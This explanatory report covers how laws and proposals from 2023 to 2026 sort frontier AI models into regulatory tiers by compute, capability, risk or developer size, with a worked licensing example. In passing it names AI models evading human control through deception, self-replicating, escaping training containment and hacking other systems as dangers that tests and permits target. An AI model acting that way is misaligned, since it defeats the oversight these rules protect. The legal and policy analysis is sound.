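# Tiered Classification of Frontier AI Models in Laws and Legislative Proposals, 2023 to 2026

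## What does it mean to sort AI models into legal tiers?

A tier is a legal class of artificial intelligence (AI) models, or of the companies that build them, in a scheme where higher classes carry more duties than lower ones. Since 2023, governments, legislators and advocacy groups have proposed such schemes, and the European Union and three American states have passed theirs into law. The schemes concern foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models.

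*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for treating frontier models as a separate class. Such a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, for example enough knowledge of biology to guide a non-expert towards a weapon. Once it is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it, and its capabilities can spread quickly to others. The paper's proposals ranged from registration and reporting to licences. But it defined a frontier model by whether the model "could" have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues conceded was too imprecise for a regulation, so lawmakers have had to find a more definite criterion.

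A legal tier combines a test for which models or companies belong to it with a list of duties for those that do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The test has proved more contentious than the duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rules impose similar duties, such as assessing dangerous capabilities and disclosing a safety plan,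 but differ on what to govern.

### What a test can measure

Lawmakers can sort AI models into tiers by four main criteria: the risk a model poses, its capabilities, the compute used to train it, and the size of the company behind it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk, capability and compute thresholds, and propose a different use for each.

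A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such limits routinely. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds come closest to what a regulator cares about, but no one can yet estimate such chances reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore oppose using a risk estimate alone to decide whether a company may release a model.

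A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown by testing, above which extra safeguards are due. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained a threshold of roughly this kind. Its definition of "dual-use foundation model" covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Testing for an ability is easier than estimating the risk from it, which also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared, but it is still difficult. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that accurate tests of such broad models are notoriously hard to create and that developers can generally run them only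 after training. A law that relied on capability alone would therefore do little to regulate the training itself.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A model trained with less compute sometimes outperforms one trained with more. However, a developer can measure compute, and can forecast it before training begins. Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. Capability thresholds would then determine when a developer must add safeguards, and risk estimates would help to set those thresholds. This approach seems sensible, but it requires people to run the capability tests and judge the results. The American state laws instead combine a compute threshold with the size of the company.

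Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using mainly the size of the company to decide which developers to regulate. They suggest a trigger such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and compare it with the way American law regulates banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. They argue that models change too fast, and combine with too much other software, for any property of a single model to serve as a test for long. State laws partly follow this approach. Illinois places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). However, compute still matters indirectly, because a "frontier developer" of any size must have trained a frontier model, which most American texts define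 by a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

When a law has two criteria, joining them with "or" rather than "and" can greatly change which models it covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used "or" in one version and "and" in another. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 operations *or* with performance similar to what such models had in 2024. Its reach would have grown as developers learned to do more with less compute. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* with training costs above $100 million, so it would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The European test is looser than either version because a model above the threshold can belong to the class, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

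### How to count training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Nobody counts these one by one. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission offers an approximation that researchers also use:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

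Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed both numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and its main stage of training ran through 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the total that Meta published. The model is above the European line of 10^25 and below the American line of 10^26, which it would have reached with about 2.6 times as much compute. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent in such estimates, and an error of that size would not carry Llama across either line. Many other models fall in the same gap. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and only a handful above 10^26.

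The formula needs an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active per token. By that method, a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, has a tenth of the training compute of a model that uses all 400 billion on the same data.

A developer can work from its hardware records instead. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, by each chip's peak speed, and by the share of that speed the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

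Both methods leave open which operations count toward the total. For models that may carry systemic risk, the Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. The last exclusion could be large. The Commission's guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and other authorities could draw the boundary elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states may do so, in which case similarly worded laws would cover a model in one state but not in another.

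### From reporting to prohibition

The lightest duty is to report. Under Executive Order 14110, companies had to notify the government before developing a model above the order's compute threshold, but they did not have to wait for an answer. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the values of its parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

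California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices. Each must write a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and post it on its website (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A New York State Senate text for that state's RAISE Act uses almost the same words. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", which is fair, although the law binds developers to the commitments they choose to include in their frameworks.

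An audit adds an outside check on whether the company has done what it should. Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Up to this point the company still decides whether to train or release a model, but under a licensing system a regulator decides. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill from an American advocacy group, would have required permits for the more worrying AI systems. *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), a blog commentary on the draft, notes that a developer would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. Under such a system, a regulator's delay can hold up a model as effectively as a refusal.

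The strictest rule a law can attach to a tier is a ban, under which no one may build or release a model in that tier, whatever precautions they offer. A power to suspend is milder because it applies to one developer's model and lapses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes such a power in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress. The Secretary of Commerce could halt work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

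Duties usually accumulate from one tier to the next. Under the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier would include all the duties of the tiers below it. In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

Some developers also grade their own models using developer safety levels, which are levels or thresholds in a company's policy that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are one example. The company sets these commitments itself and can change them, unless a law makes them binding.

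### Models graded and uses graded

The AI Act is better known for another set of classes, which sort uses of AI. It bans some uses, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as sifting job applications, under strict conditions. Most other uses carry light duties or none.

These classes are separate from the classes of models. A model with systemic risk keeps that status whether an employer uses it to rank applicants or a cook uses it to find recipes. A simple program for ranking applicants can be a high-risk system even if its training took almost no compute. The duties for a model fall on its developer, while the duties for a system fall mostly on whoever builds or runs it.

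The main schemes that grade models or developers date from October 2023 onwards. Those from 2023 and 2024 graded models. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the company Gladstone AI produced for review by the US State Department, contains one such scheme. American legislators have since turned to grading developers by size, most recently in the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

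| Date | Scheme | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, United States | Models |
| February 2024 | Action plan by Harris and colleagues | Models |
| April 2024 | Model bill of the Center for AI Policy | Models |
| August 2024 | AI Act, European Union (entry into force) | General-purpose models |
| September 2024 | SB 1047, California (veto) | Models |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California | Developers |
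| December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Developers |
| July 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Developers |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, United States (bill) | Developers |

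## What does the lightest tier, a duty only to report, require?

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell the government about a model but leaves every decision about that model to the developer. The main American example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which lasted just under fifteen months. It defined one class of model, the "dual-use foundation model", and required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies building or planning to build such models.

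### Which models the order covered

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. To meet the definition's capability threshold, the model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

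The order gave three examples of what such a model might do: help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents still met the definition if it had the underlying knowledge.

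Officials could not apply the last condition without testing each model. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

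The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because models of genes and proteins are much smaller than chatbots and could still help someone design a pathogen. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed. At that speed, the cluster would pass the general threshold of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days and the biological threshold of 10^23 in about 17 minutes.

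### What companies had to report

Developers had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. With their red-team results, they had to describe any measures they had taken to improve those results or make the model more secure.

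The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, use of the model to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that tested carefully would have had more bad results to report than one that did not.

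Owners of large clusters had to disclose only each cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. This gave officials a way to notice a large training run that nobody had reported.

### Why the order demanded information and no safeguards

An executive order can direct agencies to use only the regulatory powers that Congress has already granted. Biden therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, to require these reports. Commerce quoted the provision he used in its September 2024 Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The provision allows the president to obtain information, require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act,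 and it expressly includes studies of what the country's industrial base can do.

That provision entitles officials to information but does not allow them to make a developer add a safeguard, repeat a test or postpone a release. A company that had taken no safety measures could therefore comply by reporting that it had taken none.

The order used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose rules making cloud providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This too was mainly a duty to report, although providers would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers.

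### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. With two days to spare, on 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to replace this single survey with a permanent routine for "covered U.S. persons", the term that Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* highlights. The routine would have worked as follows:

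1. Every quarter, a company above the thresholds would tell BIS whether it was developing a covered model or cluster, or intended to within six months.
2. If it was, BIS would send detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and on anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or raised national security concerns.
3. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer.
4. In later quarters it would report only changes. If there were none, a simple notice would do.
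5. A company that dropped below the thresholds would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

The notice presented the thresholds as the order's, but at least one differed. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have covered clusters networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster, while the order set the threshold at 100. The higher threshold would have left out some slower clusters.

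BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the underlying executive order through another, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in force, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

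### Is a duty to report enough?

The best argument for requiring only reports is that mistakes do little harm. If the threshold is set too low, developers of harmless models have some unnecessary paperwork, but they aren't delayed as they would be under a licensing law. They already have most of the facts they must report, and they can keep working while officials read the reports.

In its 2024 notice, BIS said the rule was needed partly because officials had to know how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. A legislature without this basic information is poorly placed to write detailed safety rules. Reports that gave both a model's training compute and its red-team results would also have helped Commerce keep the thresholds up to date, as the order required.

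One objection is that the reporting requirement relied on a strained reading of the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the Act to keep the military supplied, but most people use these models for civilian purposes, and it is not obvious why an official concerned with industrial supply needs to know whether a model can copy itself. BIS answered that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already build AI into their products, so the government must know which models are reliable and secure enough for defence work. It added that hostile states or terrorists might use the models, and that the government must prepare for what they can do. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security.

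This answer seems adequate for what BIS proposed to collect. The Act's language is broad, and test results on biological weapons or software flaws clearly concern defence. The Act would be a much weaker basis for requiring reports on fraud or discrimination, which limits how far such a duty could grow. The order's other legal weakness, that the next president could revoke it in a day, turned out to matter more. The lowest tiers of California's SB 53 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act do not have this problem, because they are part of legislation.

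A more serious objection is that the rule would have given the government no power to act on what it read. If a company had reported that its new model gave non-experts real help with a pathogen, and that it would release the model the following week, BIS could not have used the rule to stop it. Defenders can reply that officials who know of a danger can still warn the company, keep the model out of government systems, pay for defences or ask Congress for new powers. BIS itself mentioned some of these uses, including investment to counter dangerous capabilities. But most of them take months, and a company can release a model in a day. Reporting alone is suitable while even the worst models are not very dangerous, and becomes less adequate as models improve.

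The last objection is about secrecy. Companies had reason to worry that a foreign intelligence service would want a government file describing their plans for the next six months and the security around their weights. BIS conceded that the information was "extremely sensitive", asked for advice on how to store it, and said the Act's confidentiality protections would cover everything companies submitted. Those protections may reassure companies, but they leave outside researchers and the public unable to check either the developers' claims or the government's response to them. California chose publication instead, at least for safety frameworks. A government could do both by publishing a summary and keeping the security details confidential.

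### The executive order of June 2026

After the revocation, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary arrangement. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

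The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which comes before public release, though Newsday described the process as vetting before public release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

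This goes further than Biden's order because officials can examine the model itself and need not rely on the company's account of it. But it is also much weaker, since no developer has to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Its criterion is a narrow capability threshold. It would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, whereas the 2023 definition covered both dangers. The tests are classified, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer could work out in advance whether a model would cross 10^26 operations, but it may have to ask the government whether the model will meet this threshold.

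The framework raised the problem of secrecy again. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. This complaint is stronger than the one about Biden's reports, because companies can have good reasons to keep their answers confidential, but those reasons hardly apply to the programme's rules.

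### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The document is two pages long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

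- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

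The Accord's reporting duty is weaker than that of Biden's 2023 order because reports go to the company's own board instead of the government. But the Accord also asks for controls and an audit, which the order did not require. None of it is enforceable, however. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

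The Accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The date for the board committee is less firm, as the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had reached any findings.

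Neither 2026 measure sorts models into tiers. The June order creates one category but imposes no duties to the government on developers of models in it. The Accord has no categories and applies the same four layers to all six companies, with no threshold that triggers further requirements for more dangerous models. Its signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

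Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, wants the law to go further. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that outside scrutiny should increase with risk, and that the government should have to test the most advanced models before release.

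## How would a licensing law grade models by level of concern?

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. The most detailed American draft of a licensing law is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that the Center for AI Policy put on its website in March 2024 and announced that April. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully. The draft corresponds to one part of the Gladstone AI action plan, according to the center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024).

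The bill would have created the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The agency would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern.

### The four levels

| Level | Initial test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more, unless the system belongs at a higher level | Register the training plan; test every month; stop training if the system scores 80 percent on a listed benchmark |
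| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | Left for the agency to define within 12 months | Left for the agency to set within 30 months |

The compute figures are only a starting point. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the draft section by section on his blog thezvi, quotes definitions based on how dangerous a system could be. A low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability, for instance if it proves somewhat more powerful than its developer expected. The draft's examples of major security risks are faster development of biological weapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents.

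The 10^24 threshold is low, at a hundredth of the level at which Biden's executive order required reports. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, which would take a thousand Nvidia H100 chips a little over three weeks at half their peak speed.

The second half of the test for high concern is unusual because it covers any system at or very near the frontier, even if nobody has found a dangerous capability in it. The reason given is that the threats from such a system are "not yet fully understood". The most capable models each year would therefore need permits regardless of how they did in safety tests.

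For the top level, the draft lists only factors for the agency to consider, including whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there are mathematical proofs that it is aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Mowshowitz points out that a system unable to do these things would hardly be of extremely high concern. He reads the level as an effective ban until someone invents better safety methods.

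### One model's route to a permit

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training it would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model starts at medium concern. Before training, the company registers who will do the work and where, the most compute it will use, the model's purpose, and the model's final scores on benchmarks the agency selects. Mowshowitz notes that asking for the scores is odd because the model does not exist yet. The company would presumably supply a forecast.

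Training begins, and the company tests the model every month. In the fourth month, the model scores 82 percent on one of the listed benchmarks. This makes it a high-concern system, so the company must report the result and stop training. The company runs these tests itself and has a reason to want a low score. The draft makes deliberate sabotage of a benchmark score a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz would make it a felony because, he argues, it amounts to lying on an application.

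To go on, the company needs several narrow permits. A hardware permit covers one collection of machines, a training permit covers one system with the features the company declared, a weights permit covers one set of weights, and a deployment permit covers one final version for a specified set of users. Any substantial change requires a new application. The company could perhaps apply for the first three permits together, but it cannot apply to deploy a final version until that version exists, so it faces at least two rounds of review.

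The agency scores each application. Some factors apply throughout, such as the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its resources and reputation. Others depend on the permit:

- for hardware, how the company checks its customers' identities and guards the machines against hackers and thieves;
- for weights, how it prevents theft and limits access, and how dangerous the weights are;
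- for training, the most capable system it intends to build, why that would be safe, its theory of how capabilities will develop, what it will do if the theory fails, and how it will stop the model from escaping;
- for deployment, evidence that the model is robustly aligned, plans to trace, monitor and shut it down, and the danger that it could advance AI research, copy itself or help with weapons and hacking.

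The third of these would require a company that forecast a score of 60 percent and got 82 to explain the difference. The agency could also demand outside audits, attempts to break into the company's systems, watermarks, liability insurance or limits on compute.

Three "AI judges", who are human officials, then decide the case. The agency picks them at random, and private technical evaluators assist them. The judges can approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. They have 60 days, although the draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the staff to meet this deadline. Even if the agency meets it, two rounds could take four months.

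A company refused a license can appeal to a permanent board, which may consider the whole matter afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake, but in licensing the worse mistake may be approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz prints, found that the text partly remedies this by giving a second agency official legal standing to contest decisions by the agency's head that are not cautious enough.

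A company that trained the model after the agency refused its application would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison according to Mowshowitz. Training it without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour, which would give reckless developers a reason not to apply.

The draft gives narrow systems a fast track, with an application form of under two pages. It names self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, the search for mineral deposits, search engines and image generators. The list classifies systems by their purpose, even though the danger depends on their capabilities. Robins saw a large loophole, because a powerful model built for one task may also acquire broad abilities. For example, a model might have to learn a great deal about the rest of the world to predict supply and demand very well.

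### The 2025 version

The group published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new draft exempts makers of narrow AI and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The company in the example above would almost certainly be exempt, because its training run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which would cost around $10 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

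The draft would also require independent private auditors to confirm that a developer's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate before the developer could receive a deployment permit. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit. The draft also sets minimum security standards for AI data centres and compensates innocent parties for losses caused by the government's emergency interventions.

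These changes address some criticisms of the first draft. Small and medium-sized developers no longer have to deal with the agency, and the agency needs fewer experts because others do the first assessment. But a dangerous model that was cheap to train would now escape oversight, whereas the 2024 draft would at least have required monthly tests. Auditors who compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on the federal office's ability to recognise a poor audit.

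The Center for AI Policy called the new draft "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of human survival. The 2024 bill had no sponsor in Congress when its critics discussed it that year, and Green-Lowe eventually told supporters that the group would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days.

### Proposals from the Senate

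Senators who proposed licences or compulsory reviews have mostly set a single cutoff for which models are covered. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a short licensing framework in September 2023; the AGORA database has a copy, titled *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. An independent body would license companies that make sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework has no levels and no compute threshold.

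Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed something closer to a tiered system in April 2024. Their plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, covers only the most advanced future models, and only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A single threshold determines which models need a licence, but the terms of the licence depend on the model's risk. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one for vetted customers only. Officials would grade a model after examining it, which is more accurate than grading it by compute beforehand but makes the result harder for the developer to predict.

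The resulting bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, has a single class. A model is covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. Because of the condition about users, a developer could argue that a model it kept in-house was not covered. A new office in the Commerce Department would review models before deployment. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition, but only Congress could make them. AGORA summarises the bill as prohibiting the deployment of risky models and lists it as defunct.

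Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also sets a single threshold at 10^26 operations. It would have the Department of Energy run the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this pre-market approval, and reports that some support the choice of department because of its supercomputers and experience in national security research. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, another federal bill, includes a similar programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* objects that the department would have 90 days and no extra money to set it up, and that CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre, already has relationships with the developers.

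A single threshold is easier to write and enforce. But the Center for AI Policy's medium level, unlike any of the Senate proposals, lets officials learn about a model and requires its developer to test it regularly before anyone needs permission.

### Is a permit a prior restraint?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government measure that blocks speech in advance, and American courts presume that most are invalid. The objection applies only if training or releasing a model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does.

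The best reply comes from Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect some protection for text that people produce with a model. Even then, they argue, a licensing system would be an "administrative" prior restraint, like a permit for a parade, and courts allow these if they have four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier development, so he is not a neutral party.)

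The 2024 bill does only moderately well on these four conditions. It sets a 60-day deadline and allows appeals to the courts. However, it leaves most of the permit criteria to the agency, and the scoring system seems to make the applicant prove its case. The draft also bars courts from setting aside a stricter rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so poses no major security risk or that the agency exceeded its powers.

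Tests for dangerous knowledge look at what a model writes, so a court might also treat them as regulation of the content of speech. The government would then have to show that its rules were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, at least for biological weapons. They cite a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They are less sure that a court would accept more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

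Duffield's conclusion is too strong, but he identifies a real weakness. A legislature could fix most of it by specifying what an applicant must do to get a permit and requiring the agency to justify any refusal. The top level would be harder to defend, since Mark and Scher think an outright prohibition comes closer to the kind of restraint that courts nearly always reject.

### Low thresholds and open criteria

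Mowshowitz supports most of the bill's aims, so his criticisms deserve some attention. He thinks 10^24 is too low a threshold for medium concern. Registering a harmless model would be a small burden on its developer, as it was under Biden's reporting duty. But the developer would also have to test the model every month during training, and a single benchmark score could force it to halt and apply for permits. The burden of a low threshold therefore depends on how well the benchmarks identify dangerous models, and a test of general ability would stop many harmless ones.

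His larger complaint is that the permit criteria are so open that a company could spend heavily on a model, try to score well on everything, and still not know what would get it approved. He would turn many of the scoring factors into fixed requirements. Nobody yet knows the right requirements, and Congress is too slow to revise them, which is the usual argument for leaving the criteria open. But these points justify letting an agency write and change the rules, rather than deciding each case without rules.

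### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The 2024 draft tells the agency to weigh this danger against the benefits of open and collaborative development, and forbids automatic refusals. But Mowshowitz finds that an open model must fail five of the original eight deployment criteria, because its developer cannot trace it, keep it out of countries without adequate AI laws, prevent risky modifications or shut it down, and users can train away its alignment. He thinks any reasonable set of criteria would have to make a high-concern model with open weights illegal.

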